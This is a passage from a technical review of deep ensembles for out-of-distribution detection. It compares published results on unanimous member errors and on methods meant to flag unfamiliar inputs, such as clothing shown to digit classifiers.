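In *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023) used different random seeds to train five copies of DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, on ImageNet photographs. They then tested ensembles of one to four copies. The table gives their results for softmax confidence on two sets of unfamiliar images, nature photographs from iNaturalist and close-ups of textures.

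| Members | Nature photographs: AUROC | Nature photographs: FPR95 | Textures: AUROC | Textures: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.870 | 58.4% | 0.806 | 66.3% |
| 2 | 0.883 | 54.7% | 0.816 | 64.1% |
| 3 | 0.888 | 53.6% | 0.820 | 63.4% |
| 4 | 0.889 | 53.4% | 0.821 | 63.4% |

The second member brings most of the improvement and the fourth hardly any, as expected from the linear model of an ensemble. In that model, the second member removes half of the variance of the independent errors, the third a further sixth and the fourth a further twelfth. The gains in AUROC on nature photographs (1.30, 0.46 and 0.19 points) are in almost the same proportions. If the pattern continued, an unlimited number of members would reach an AUROC of only about 0.896. This rough extrapolation from four ensemble sizes suggests that most of what this detector misses is common to all the members.

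Other detectors benefited more. RankFeat removes the dominant pattern from a network's internal features before scoring an image. With four members instead of one, its AUROC on nature photographs rose from 0.842 to 0.918, and its FPR95 fell from 63.1% to 40.9%. Fang and colleagues suggest that separately trained networks differ more in their internal features than in their logits, so averaging features combines more varied information.

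### Different starts, data and architectures

A network's random start affects its response to unfamiliar images much more than its accuracy. Fang and colleagues' five DenseNets each classified between 74.2% and 74.5% of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly. But the share of nature photographs they accepted as familiar ranged from 46.6% to 84.7% with RankFeat, and from 55.7% to 61.0% with softmax confidence. Depending on the detector, chance may therefore considerably affect results from a single network, such as Dupont's 63.4% for clothing.

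An ensemble also needs separately trained members to get the full benefit. In another test, Fang and colleagues made copies of a trained network by nudging its weights in random directions. Averaging these copies improved accuracy and detection a little, but averaging networks trained from different random starts improved both more.

Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, directly counted how often two members make the same mistake, which detection scores don't measure. Their measure, average wrong agreement, is the share of cases, across every pair of members and every test image, in which both members choose the same wrong label. They also counted the cases in which both are wrong but choose different labels.

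Hepburn and colleagues built two kinds of ensemble for CIFAR-10. In the first, members started from different random weights and trained on the same half of the training photographs. In the second, two copies of a network started from the same weights and trained on different halves. They then made more members for the second ensemble by averaging the two copies' weights in various proportions. This averaging works when the loss stays low along the straight line between the two sets of weights, a property known as linear mode connectivity.

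| Network | Different starts: same wrong label | Different starts: two different wrong labels | One start: same wrong label | One start: two different wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-22 | 10.5% | 8.1% | 19.7% | 4.5% |
| VGG-11 | 11.2% | 7.6% | 19.6% | 4.3% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 18.5% | 20.6% | 24.5% | 16.5% |

For the two convolutional networks, ResNet-22 and VGG-11, members from the same start made the same mistake nearly twice as often as members from different starts. Ensembles of members from the same start were also less accurate. When Hepburn and colleagues averaged the members' predictions for ResNet-22, accuracy was 72.2% with one start and 78.2% with different starts. But blends of the same two networks are bound to resemble each other, so these results don't show that varying the start matters more than varying the data.

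The figures for different starts are more informative about ordinary deep ensembles. When two such ResNets were both wrong, they chose the same wrong label 56% of the time (10.5 out of 18.6). Two members picking at random from the nine wrong labels would match 11% of the time. Part of the excess must come from the photographs, because a cat that looks like a dog will mislead most classifiers in the same way. Every test image belonged to one of the ten classes, so the experiment measures shared mistakes on hard images that have a correct label. An image with no correct label, like a coat shown to a digit classifier, might produce more agreement or less.

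Mixing architectures also adds variety. Kardan and colleagues compared two pairs of ImageNet classifiers, one with the same architecture and one with different architectures (DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161). On SVHN house numbers, the same-architecture pair had an AUROC of 0.377, which means that the house numbers usually scored as more familiar than ImageNet photographs. The mixed pair had an AUROC of 0.973. On textures, the two pairs were almost equal, at 0.767 and 0.765.

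The mixed pair also had the advantage of deeper, more accurate networks, which were ready-made models. Kardan and colleagues give no separate scores for these networks, so the pair's success on house numbers may come from better members rather than from the mixture.

The researchers had more control over their proposed method, the fitted ensemble, which changes what the members learn. Alongside ordinary digit classifiers, it includes networks that sort digits into pairs such as "0 or 1" and "8 or 9". A digit can't be more probable than a pair that contains it, so the ensemble caps each digit's probability at the lowest value that any network gives to the digit or its pair. If an ordinary classifier gives 8 a probability of 0.99 but another network gives "8 or 9" only 0.30, the 8 gets at most 0.30.

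With 25 networks, this method was highly confident about 15.5% of the notMNIST letters, compared with 34% for the 50 ordinary networks. Taking the smallest of several values can only lower confidence, so more varied members may not explain all of the reduction. The ImageNet results are harder to explain that way, because a general fall in confidence doesn't change AUROC. A classifier that combined two pair-sorting networks reached an AUROC of 0.874 on house numbers, while one ordinary network with the same architecture and nearly the same accuracy reached 0.402. Detection can vary a lot between random starts, so the comparison would need repeating before one could rely on it.

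### Does disagreement add anything?

An ensemble can be uncertain about an image because its members disagree or because each member is itself unsure. A single network can express the second kind of uncertainty but not the first. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, investigated how much the first kind contributes. Instead of entropy, they mainly used a measure based on squared probabilities, which for ten classes is

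U(p) = 1 − [p(0)² + p(1)² + … + p(9)²]

U is 0 when one class has all the probability and 0.9 when all ten are equally likely. The ensemble's uncertainty then splits exactly into two parts:

U of the averaged prediction = average U of the members + variance between the members

The variance here is the variance in the members' probabilities for each class, summed over the classes. If one of two members gives a 3 a probability of 1 and the other gives an 8 a probability of 1, the averaged prediction has U = 0.5, all of it from variance. If both members give each of those digits a probability of 0.5, U is still 0.5, but the variance is zero.

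Abe and colleagues trained ensembles of five on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on ordinary test images and on shifted images, which show the same classes but come from a new source or have artificial damage such as blur. Variance between members was higher on the shifted images, as proponents of ensembles expect. But among images on which the individual members were equally uncertain, the variance was almost the same for shifted and ordinary images. Once you know how uncertain the individual members are, their disagreement therefore adds very little information about whether the image is shifted.

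They also asked whether a larger network could replace an ensemble. The variance between members equals the ensemble's improvement over its average member in Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities. For each CIFAR-10 test image, they compared the improvement from combining four ResNet-18s with the improvement from using one wider network that performed about as well overall as the ensemble. The correlation between the two improvements was 0.81 on these images and 0.76 on a newly collected test set, so the wider network tends to help with the same images as the ensemble.

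The same held for overall performance on shifted images. Abe and colleagues plotted it against performance on ordinary images for many single networks and found that ensembles followed the same trend, improving on shifted images by about as much as their gains on ordinary images would predict. Mixing architectures in an ensemble brought no extra robustness either, which is another reason to be cautious about the mixed pair's success on house numbers.

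Every image in these tests had a correct answer among the available labels. "Truck" is still the right label for a blurred photograph of a truck, and members that are confident about it will often agree because they are correct. Given a picture of a coat, digit classifiers could each be certain and still choose different digits, as Google PAIR expects in its essay. Disagreement would then provide information that the members' own confidence doesn't, and the results for shifted photographs can't rule this out.

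Kirsch's width experiment allows a rough check on clothing images, because predictive entropy is the sum of disagreement and the members' average entropy. In his narrowest ensemble, mean predictive entropy was 0.482 higher on clothing than on digits, and disagreement accounted for 0.188 of that increase, or 39%. In the widest ensemble, it accounted for 0.100 of a 0.275 increase, or 36%. At both widths, most of the increase therefore came from the members' own uncertainty. Abe and colleagues held the members' uncertainty fixed, but these averages don't, so they don't show how much disagreement would add once that uncertainty is known.

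These findings are compatible with the evidence that made ensembles a standard method. Kirsch cites a 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues as showing that ensembles outperform more complex Bayesian methods on many tasks, including calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match the rate of correct answers. Such comparisons can help a user choose a method, but they can't by themselves show whether an ensemble performs better because its members disagree or because several networks have more capacity than one.

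Abe and colleagues accept that an ensemble improves on its own members, but claim that a suitable larger network can provide the same benefits. They concede that training one to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward. An ensemble may therefore still be the easier option, even if its disagreement contributes little.

Fang and colleagues made a similar comparison on images from unfamiliar sources, using three DenseNet-121s (about 24 million parameters in total) and one ResNet-50 (26 million). With softmax confidence, the DenseNets had an AUROC of 0.888 on nature photographs, against 0.875 for the ResNet, and they also did slightly better on textures. But with GradNorm, a detector that scores images by the size of the network's gradients, the ResNet was generally better. Because the DenseNets and the ResNet differ in architecture as well as number, the small advantage with softmax confidence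 may not come from ensembling.

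## Attempts to detect the clothing better

When all members of a digit ensemble label a coat as an 8, their averaged probabilities don't reveal the error. Some methods change the training so that members disagree about such images. Others look for signs of unfamiliarity in the logits, internal features or pixels. The gains on digits and clothing are mostly small, partly because a single network can already reach an AUROC of about 0.98.

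### Rewarding disagreement on random inputs

Ordinary training never penalises members for agreeing about a coat. Jain, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles*, add a reward for disagreeing. The members jointly minimise

average training loss − γ × average variance of the members' predictions on random inputs

The number γ sets the size of the reward. Jain and colleagues recommend the largest γ that doesn't make predictions worse on held-out familiar data.

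They draw the random inputs uniformly from the whole input space and prove that this is the best choice in the worst case. Suppose there are N possible inputs and the source of unfamiliar inputs is unknown. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how poorly a distribution Q approximates that source. In the worst case, the source always produces the same input x, and the divergence is −ln Q(x). A uniform Q limits this to ln N. Any other Q gives some input a probability below 1/N, so its worst-case divergence exceeds ln N.

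This guarantee is weak for images. There are 256^784 possible images in the MNIST format, so ln N is about 4,350, and practically every image drawn uniformly looks like static. The method therefore relies on the assumption that disagreement on static will carry over to images of clothing.

Jain and colleagues tested only regression, where networks predict a number. In a one-dimensional example, the members of an ordinary ensemble agreed too closely in a region without training data, even when there were 120 of them. The predictions of four members trained with the reward for disagreement spread out there. Ensembles of four also learned to predict age from 2,000 photographs of men, which excluded the oldest 10% of people. On the oldest faces, the reward lowered the average loss from 1.31 to 1.13, while rewarding disagreement only on the training images lowered it to 1.26. The reward also slightly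 improved predictions on familiar ages. The loss on the oldest faces varied a lot between the 20 runs, with standard deviations of about 0.2, but Jain and colleagues report that the improvement over the ordinary ensemble is statistically significant.

This experiment measures how good the predictions are, not whether the ensemble detects images without a valid answer, because an old face still has a correct age. It is still unknown whether static would help with coats, though ACET's training on altered noise reduced confidence on clothing, which is somewhat encouraging. The reward doubles the size of each training batch, which mainly takes more memory, and predictions need the same amount of computation as before.

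### A favourite digit for each member

Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, tried a different way to make members disagree and did test it on clothing. Their conflictual loss gives each member a favourite class. For ten digits the ensemble has ten members, or a multiple of ten. The member that favours digit c minimises the sum, over all training images, of

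−ln p(y) − λ ln p(c)

where y is the correct digit. The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss. The second acts like extra training examples that carry the label c whatever the image shows. With λ at 0.05, there is one such example for every 20 real ones.

Fellaji and colleagues trained fully connected networks of several widths on MNIST subsets of many sizes, and averaged the results over all combinations.

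| | Plain ensemble | Conflictual ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test digits | 93.5% | 93.9% |
| Disagreement on test digits | 0.014 | 0.245 |
| AUROC of disagreement, digits against clothing | 0.883 | 0.862 |

The ensemble members disagreed far more, but the added disagreement was about digits, and detection of clothing got slightly worse on average. Fellaji and colleagues mainly wanted disagreement to grow with network size, as Bayesian theory suggests it should. On MNIST it did so in 96% of their comparisons, compared with none for the plain ensemble. The conflictual ensemble did detect clothing well when training digits were scarce. When trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested with house numbers as the unfamiliar images, it raised AUROC from 0.691 to 0.742.

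A calculation suggests why more disagreement need not help. For a clearly written 8, the loss is lowest when the member that favours 3 gives 0.952 to the 8 and 0.048 to the 3. Ten members that all learn this perfectly have a disagreement of about 0.10 on an ordinary digit. Suppose that on a coat they fall back on the best constant prediction, the behaviour that Kang and colleagues describe. The member that favours 3 then gives 0.143 to the 3 and 0.095 to every other digit, and disagreement is only 0.009. In this idealised case, the coat would look more familiar than the digit. Real networks presumably fall between this case and one in which each member's favoured digit dominates its predictions on strange images.

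Training took about 5% longer than for a plain ensemble of ten (117 GPU-hours against 111 for all the MNIST runs). The larger drawback is that the ensemble needs at least as many members as there are classes, so a classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 classes would need 1,000 networks.

### Disagreement on unlabelled images

Three groups (Lee, Yao and Finn; Pagliardini and colleagues; and Tifrea and colleagues) have trained ensembles to disagree on unlabelled data. This replaces static with real examples, which may be much closer to what the ensemble will be given later. The usual loss on labelled digits keeps the members accurate, while an added term rewards them for labelling the unlabelled images differently. This takes extra work to collect those images and extra computation to process them during training.

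The linear model of an ensemble used earlier shows why the unlabelled images must resemble the unfamiliar images the ensemble will later meet. Suppose two members both favour 8 over 3 by a margin of 6 on an image of a coat. Training then raises one member's margin on an unlabelled image by 10 and lowers the other's by 10, with the smallest possible change to the weights. That change is proportional to the unlabelled image. If the two images have the same length as vectors, the members' margins on the coat therefore move in opposite directions by 10 times the cosine of the angle between the images.

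If the unlabelled image is another coat and the cosine is 0.9, the margins move by 9. One member's margin rises to 15 and the other's falls to −3, so they now disagree. If the image is less similar and the cosine is 0.3, the margins become 9 and 3, and both members still vote for 8. Disagreement can spread further in a deep network than in a linear one, because images with different pixels may share features, but their features still have to overlap.

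An unlabelled pool may also contain ordinary digits. Rewarding disagreement on these digits conflicts with classifying them correctly, because two members that give different labels to the same 8 can't both be right. Abe and colleagues, who had questioned whether ensembles are necessary, presented evidence in 2023 that forced diversity can harm accuracy. In regression tests by Jain and colleagues, moderate values of γ did no harm on familiar data, but large values fairly consistently made predictions worse.

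### Searching for a dissenting network

Instead of training an ensemble and hoping that its members differ on a coat, one can search for a network that dissents on that particular coat. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models*, call their version QUAM. It starts from one trained network and changes its weights to make the prediction on the test image as different as possible, while the network must still fit the training digits nearly as well as before. Each search minimises

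−(difference from the original prediction) + c × (training loss − original training loss − γ)

Here γ is the permitted rise in training loss, and c grows during the search so that exceeding γ is penalised more heavily. In practice, QUAM runs one search per class, each steering the network towards a different label for the image. The final score is a weighted average of how far the predictions of all the networks found during these searches diverge from the original prediction, with more weight given to networks with a lower training loss.

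This can expose clothing through pixels at the edge of the grid. For example, suppose a linear classifier labels a coat as an 8, with a margin of 6 over 3, and the coat has 30 pixels at 0.5 that are blank, with a value of 0, in every training digit. Lowering the weight on each of those pixels by 0.5 reduces the coat's margin by 7.5, to −1.5, which changes the label to 3. The training digits' margins stay the same because those pixels are 0 in all of them. To change the label of an ordinary 8, the search would have to alter weights that also affect the margins of thousands of training 8s.

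An ensemble of five separately trained networks may never include one that disagrees in this way. According to Schweighofer and colleagues, gradient descent tends to favor the input features that predict the label most strongly, so repeated training keeps finding networks that rely on the same features. They checked this on a small two-dimensional dataset, where a slow but precise sampling method can calculate the disagreement among all plausible networks. QUAM's estimate came closest to that calculation, while the deep ensemble missed disagreement far from the boundary between the classes.

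They then trained LeNets on MNIST and measured AUROC on four unfamiliar datasets.

| Unfamiliar images | One network | Deep ensemble | QUAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST clothing | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.994 |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 0.966 | 0.990 | 0.994 |
| Handwritten letters (EMNIST) | 0.888 | 0.924 | 0.937 |
| Characters from many alphabets (Omniglot) | 0.973 | 0.983 | 0.992 |

On clothing, QUAM reduces the share of pairs in the wrong order from 1.2% to 0.6%. The ensemble scores 0.036 higher than a single network on letters but only 0.002 higher on clothing, which is less than the uncertainty in the single network's clothing score. This supports the earlier estimate that most of the ensemble's advantage in OpenOOD's combined score came from letters.

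The method requires a new set of searches for every image. Ten searches for each of 10,000 garments make 100,000, and each one has to keep checking the training loss. On ImageNet, Schweighofer and colleagues searched only over the last layer's weights. They report that scoring two whole test sets this way took less computation than training one more ensemble member.

A very flexible network might also be able to memorise a wrong label for an ordinary digit without changing its predictions for the others. The score therefore depends on how thorough the search is, as well as on whether a network that disagrees exists.

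### Comparing logits instead of probabilities

Members that all give an 8 a probability near 1 may still have very different logits. Raina (2025), in *Logit Disagreement*, uses those differences as a sign of unfamiliarity. Take the logit that each member m gives to the ensemble's predicted digit, replace negative values with a tiny positive number, and divide by the total over all members to get a share s(m). The score is

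1 / [s(1)² + s(2)² + … + s(M)²]

The score equals M when all members have the same logit and falls towards 1 when one member dominates, so a low value means high disagreement.

Suppose five members give the digit 8 logits of 7, 10, 14, 19 and 25, and every other digit a logit of 0. Each member then gives the 8 a probability of at least 0.99, so disagreement in the usual sense is about 0.002. The logit score is 4.2 instead of 5. If members typically vary less than this on real digits, the score can flag a unanimous error that the final probabilities don't show.

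Raina tested the idea on a Bayesian version of LeNet, in which every weight has a mean and a spread, and drew 500 networks from it for each score. These networks all come from one training run, so they aren't a deep ensemble.

| Score, digits against clothing | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between probabilities | 0.958 | 28.6% |
| Disagreement between logits | 0.981 | 8.7% |
| Predictive entropy | 0.988 | 6.0% |

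Comparing logits removes more than two-thirds of the false acceptances that disagreement between probabilities leaves, but predictive entropy, an existing measure, does better still. The logit score did beat entropy on Japanese characters (0.978 against 0.973), and it had a lower FPR95 on all four unfamiliar datasets when the training data was CIFAR-10. Anyone with a deep ensemble and access to its logits could calculate the logit score without extra training.

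Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, found that disagreement between probabilities detected unfamiliar images better than two other measures of disagreement. This seems to be the opposite conclusion, but they did not compare it with predictive entropy or logits. One of the other measures is the average squared difference between members' probabilities and their mean. The other, based on labels, is each member's highest probability minus the probability that member gives to the ensemble's chosen label, averaged over the members.

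For deep ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against house numbers, the usual disagreement score had an AUROC of 0.872, the squared difference 0.868 and the label-based measure 0.776. The last result is unsurprising, because the label-based measure is zero whenever all members choose the same label, however much their probabilities differ. Every unanimous error therefore gets the same score as a perfectly recognised image. Hofman and colleagues caution that their ranking of the measures may depend on the kind of unfamiliar image, and their detection tests included neither handwritten digits nor clothing.

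### Ambiguous digits mixed with clothing

Predictive entropy does well in Raina's test partly because MNIST digits are clear. A digit that looks equally like a 4 and a 9 also has high entropy, even though it is a familiar kind of image. To expose this weakness, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) built Dirty-MNIST, which combines the ordinary digits with 60,000 artificial ambiguous ones.

To make the ambiguous digits, Mukhoti and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code (32 numbers here) and reconstructs the image from it. The network can also generate images from new codes, and a code halfway between those of a 4 and a 9 may give something in between. The researchers then used an ensemble of five LeNets to screen the generated images, keeping only those for which the networks' predictions were individually uncertain but similar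 to one another.

If all members give an ambiguous digit a probability of 0.5 for 4 and 0.5 for 9, its predictive entropy is 0.69 and its disagreement is 0. If four members label a coat 8 and a fifth labels it 3, each with a probability of 0.99, its predictive entropy is 0.57 and its disagreement is 0.49. Ranking by entropy therefore makes the coat seem more familiar than the digit, while ranking by disagreement puts them in the correct order. Raina reproduces histograms of softmax entropy for networks trained on Dirty-MNIST. In these histograms, the digits and FashionMNIST clothing overlap too much for entropy to separate them well.

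Dirty-MNIST is a fair test of entropy, but it favours disagreement as a way to detect clothing. Its ambiguous digits were selected because an ensemble's members agreed on them, so a similar ensemble will give them low disagreement scores. Naturally messy handwriting might produce more disagreement. Kirsch's noisy digits, which were not selected this way, produced almost as much disagreement as clothing.

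The same problem occurs with photographs that show several objects. Li and colleagues found that ImageNet classifiers are unsure about these photographs because more than one label is correct. Scores based on label uncertainty distinguished them from photographs of unfamiliar classes with an AUROC of about 0.6.

### Judging the features instead of the label

Feature density avoids the problem by measuring how common an image's internal features are among the training images, regardless of how uncertain the label is. The usual method fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the last hidden layer's features for each class, and scores an image as unfamiliar if its features are improbable under all of these distributions. Ambiguous digits in the training set contribute to the distributions, so similar digits count as familiar.

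Mukhoti and colleagues' own detector belongs to this family of methods, which Schweighofer and colleagues describe as fast because they need only one pass through one network. On ordinary MNIST, Pearce and colleagues had found that their estimate of feature density separated digits from clothing and colour images better than softmax entropy did.

Li and colleagues object that a classifier learns only the features that help it tell its own classes apart. When they trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

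To find out how much information the features contain, they also trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector could not do. For ImageNet classifiers and unfamiliar classes of photograph, even this classifier made errors. Its AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect even with features from the largest model they tested, which was trained on internet-scale data.

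Even when the features contain the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images, a detector may fail to use it. Li and colleagues restricted the Mahalanobis distance to the directions that worked best for a given set of unfamiliar images, and AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But directions that suited one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others, so nobody can choose them without knowing in advance what kind of unfamiliar images will appear. Adding a softmax score to the distance helped some models detect textures but gave no clear advantage on nature photographs.

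The linear classifier gives a sensible estimate of the information available in the features. Li and colleagues go further and treat its remaining error as the minimum for any method based on features, which is too strong as a mathematical claim. If unfamiliar images surround the familiar ones on all sides in feature space, no straight boundary separates the two groups, but distance from the centre does.

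The objection is also weaker for digits and clothing, because Pearce and colleagues showed that a digit classifier's features usually differ between the two. It applies much more to the letter O, because training on digits gives a classifier no basis for distinguishing an O from a 0.

### Models of what digits look like

After his classifier failed on clothing, Dupont trained an autoencoder on MNIST. The autoencoder learned to describe digits instead of classifying them, so it didn't depend on what the classifier had learned. It separated clothing from digits much better than the classifier's confidence had.

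A variational autoencoder like the one Mukhoti and colleagues used minimises the sum of the reconstruction error and a penalty that keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution. This sum is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, so a low sum means that the model assigns the image a high probability density. A model trained only on handwritten digits should reconstruct a coat badly, which should produce a high sum. The method requires one additional network, which can be trained without labels.

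The method can fail badly when the model is trained on clothing and tested on digits. Li and colleagues cite Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), among others, for the finding that generative models can give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than familiar ones. Nalisnick and colleagues' models, trained on clothing, gave digits a higher likelihood, so a detector that rejects unlikely images would reject the clothing first.

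Even a crude model shows the same asymmetry. Suppose it treats every pixel as an independent draw from one bell curve, with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its training pixels. The likelihood of a set of test images then depends on the average squared distance of their pixels from μ, in units of σ²:

d = [s² + (m − μ)²] / σ²

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the test pixels. MNIST has a mean of 0.131 and a standard deviation of 0.308, while FashionMNIST has 0.286 and 0.353. Familiar images always have d = 1. Clothing under the digit model has d = 1.57, but digits under the clothing model have d = 0.95.

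With 784 pixels, the average log-likelihood falls by 392 for each unit of d. The digit model therefore gives clothing a log-likelihood about 222 lower than digits, which makes detection easy, but the clothing model gives digits a log-likelihood about 18 higher than clothing. This happens because digit pixels vary less than clothing pixels, which outweighs the difference in average brightness. Real generative models are far more detailed, so this example shows only that a reversal can have a simple cause.

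Li and colleagues argue that better models won't remove the problem, because likelihood answers a different question. To decide whether an image comes from another source, one needs the ratio

probability of the image under the other source / probability of the image under the training source

A model of digits supplies only the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Likelihood also depends on the pixel encoding. Replacing every pixel value with its square root changes the densities, even though the images are the same. The ratio does not change.

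They illustrate the argument with single numbers in place of images. Familiar values follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct model of the familiar values is centred on 0. It gives −2 and 2 the same low likelihood, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A model centred on a very large negative number fits the familiar values very badly, but it gives larger values lower likelihoods, so its AUROC is 0.92, the highest possible here.

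The same conflict appeared in their experiments. Starting from Gaussian distributions fitted to ImageNet features, they gradually replaced the true spread of the features with a uniform one. As they did, the distributions fit the familiar data less well, but detection steadily improved. They also trained models of several sizes on celebrity photographs, and those with higher likelihoods weren't consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images.

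A detector could reject images whose likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low. In the crude clothing model, this could flag digits whose likelihoods lie outside the usual range for clothing. Li and colleagues accept that how typical an image is matters more than its density. They add that "typical" can be defined in several ways, that these definitions can lead to very different detectors, and that the choice among them can be arbitrary.

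### Training on outliers

Outlier exposure gives the classifier examples of unfamiliar images and trains it to be unsure about them. Li and colleagues write the objective as

loss on labelled digits + α × cross-entropy between the outputs on outliers and the uniform distribution

The second term is smallest, at ln 10 (about 2.30), when the classifier gives every digit a probability of 0.10. If it instead gives one digit 0.99 and splits the rest equally among the other nine, the term is 6.12. α sets the weight of this term relative to accuracy on digits. Training takes more computation because each step also processes outliers, but scoring a new image takes no extra computation.

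ACET, a related method, uses noise as its outliers. It detected clothing almost perfectly with no clothing in its training data, which is the best argument for the approach, but it helped far less with handwritten letters.

Li and colleagues tested outlier exposure on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with a separate collection of photographs as outliers. Detection improved on most sets of images from new classes, but not on MNIST digits, which look very different from the outliers. The method also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar objects, where the labels are still correct. A digit classifier might lose accuracy in a similar way. If it learns to be unsure about everything that deviates from MNIST, it may also become unsure about a digit written with an unusual pen.

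A variant adds an extra class for "none of these", so a digit classifier no longer has to label a coat as a digit. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network then placed bottles and cans in the extra class, because they resemble cups, but did much worse with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Li and colleagues conclude that the extra class works when its examples represent the images the network is later given, and that expecting this is often unrealistic.

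Outlier training also changes which score to use. Fellaji and colleagues note that the training shifts epistemic uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty. If every ensemble member learns to give each digit a probability of 0.10 on a coat, predictive entropy will flag the coat but disagreement between members won't.

### What each method assumes about unseen images

Each of these methods defines "unfamiliar" using something other than the images it will eventually be given. The table lists each method's assumption and an example of how it could fail.

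| Method | What must hold for unseen images | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for disagreeing on random inputs | Disagreement learned on static carries over to them | The network treats static and coats through different features |
| Conflictual loss | Members' favourite digits influence the output more than on real digits | All members fall back on nearly the same constant |
| Disagreement on unlabelled images | They share features with the unlabelled pool | The pool contains letters and the surprise is a shoe |
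| QUAM | Their labels depend on weights that the training digits leave free | A letter O uses the same weights as a 0 |
| Logit disagreement | Members' logits vary more than on digits, even when the labels agree | All members have nearly the same large logit |
| Feature density | The classifier's features for them are rare among digits | The task never required the distinguishing feature |
| Density model of the pixels | They are less probable than familiar images | They are simpler, as digits are for a clothing model |
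| Outlier exposure or an extra class | They resemble the chosen outliers more than the trained classes | The outliers are cups and the surprise is a hamster |

A developer can check these assumptions only on images they already have. If they choose γ, λ or the outliers by looking at results on FashionMNIST, clothing is no longer an unforeseen input, and a high AUROC on it is weak evidence that the method will detect images from another unfamiliar source. In a stricter test, the developer would choose every setting using digits and one unfamiliar dataset, such as letters, and test on clothing only once, at the end.

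## Shared errors in larger models and other tasks

Unanimous errors may not be peculiar to digit ensembles, whose members are small networks that usually share an architecture and a training set. Several studies from 2026 found shared mistakes among larger and more varied models too, although most of these studies used hard questions rather than unfamiliar inputs. A better model may find the right answer among a hard question's options, but a coat has no right digit label.

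### Graph networks that barely disagree

A graph neural network makes predictions about connected items (nodes), such as points on a road network. In the common message-passing design, each layer updates a node's features by combining them with those of its neighbours.

In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) trained ensembles of five message-passing networks on eight datasets and compared the probability that an ensemble and a single network assigned to the correct answers. In earlier work on computer vision, ensembles assigned about 20% more than a single network. The graph ensembles assigned less than 1% more in classification, and typically about 5% more when predicting a number.

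The members also disagreed very little, and in classification their disagreement rarely exceeded 10% of the entropy of a uniform guess. Members should mostly agree on familiar data, so low disagreement isn't a fault in itself. On the same scale, disagreement in Kirsch's narrowest digit ensemble was about 2% on digits and 10% on clothing.

A test on unfamiliar inputs is more informative. For two of the datasets, Vieira and colleagues trained on the nodes whose neighbours were least densely connected to one another and tested on those whose neighbours were most densely connected. Predictions became much worse, and on one dataset the share of variance that the ensemble explained fell from 0.60 to 0.36. Yet the ensemble's advantage over a single network stayed below 3% on that dataset and below 1% on the other.

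These small gains are indirect evidence that the members agree. On the second dataset, which has two classes, a 1% gain corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.07 between members' probabilities for the correct class, if those probabilities average about 0.5. This figure is for an average node, so members could still disagree strongly about a few. Every node also had a correct answer, so the test is closer to giving a digit classifier a rotated digit than a coat.

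Vieira and colleagues trace the agreement to message passing, which makes predictions similar for neighbouring nodes. Take one member's deviation from the ensemble's average prediction. It is close to zero at the labelled training nodes, because all members fit those labels. Suppose it is exactly zero at a labelled node and reaches d at a node k links away. The k changes along the path add up to d, so the sum of their squares is at least d²/k. If smoothing limits the sum of squared changes to E, then

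d² ≤ k × E

With E at 0.01, a member can deviate by at most 0.2 at a node four links away. Vieira and colleagues prove a more general bound for the whole graph, assuming that the trained networks' predictions are smooth. Message passing encourages this smoothness but doesn't guarantee it.

Digit classifiers have no links between images, so this mechanism can't explain their agreement about clothing. But it shows that an architecture can make members agree even when their weights differ. When Vieira and colleagues averaged the members' weights into one network, the averaged network generally performed worse than a single member, which suggests that the members made similar predictions with quite different weights.

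The agreement can leave an ensemble with a higher loss than a constant guess. On a set of traffic speeds, the ensemble's predictions were more accurate than the guess, but its uncertainty estimates were so poor that its average loss was 2.39, compared with 1.37 for the guess. A Bayesian version of the network had a loss of 1.32, so message passing alone doesn't explain the failure.

### Seventeen models, about three voters

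Mixing models from different developers should give more variety than retraining one network. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested this with 17 vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. The models came from eight families, and those in the same family share an architecture and a training method. On 20,001 questions from a standard benchmark, the correlation between two models' per-question accuracy averaged 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them.

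Bugaud converted these correlations into an effective number of independent voters and got 2.86. On two other benchmarks and this one, the number ranged from 2.5 to 3.6. The calculation uses the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, but if all pairs of M models have the same correlation r, it simplifies to

M / [1 + (M − 1) r²]

With 17 uncorrelated models, this gives 17. If every correlation is 0.53, the average between families, it gives 3.1. Bugaud attributes the loss of voters to family structure, but the correlation between families alone would produce nearly all of it. Choosing one model from each developer would therefore not make the errors independent.

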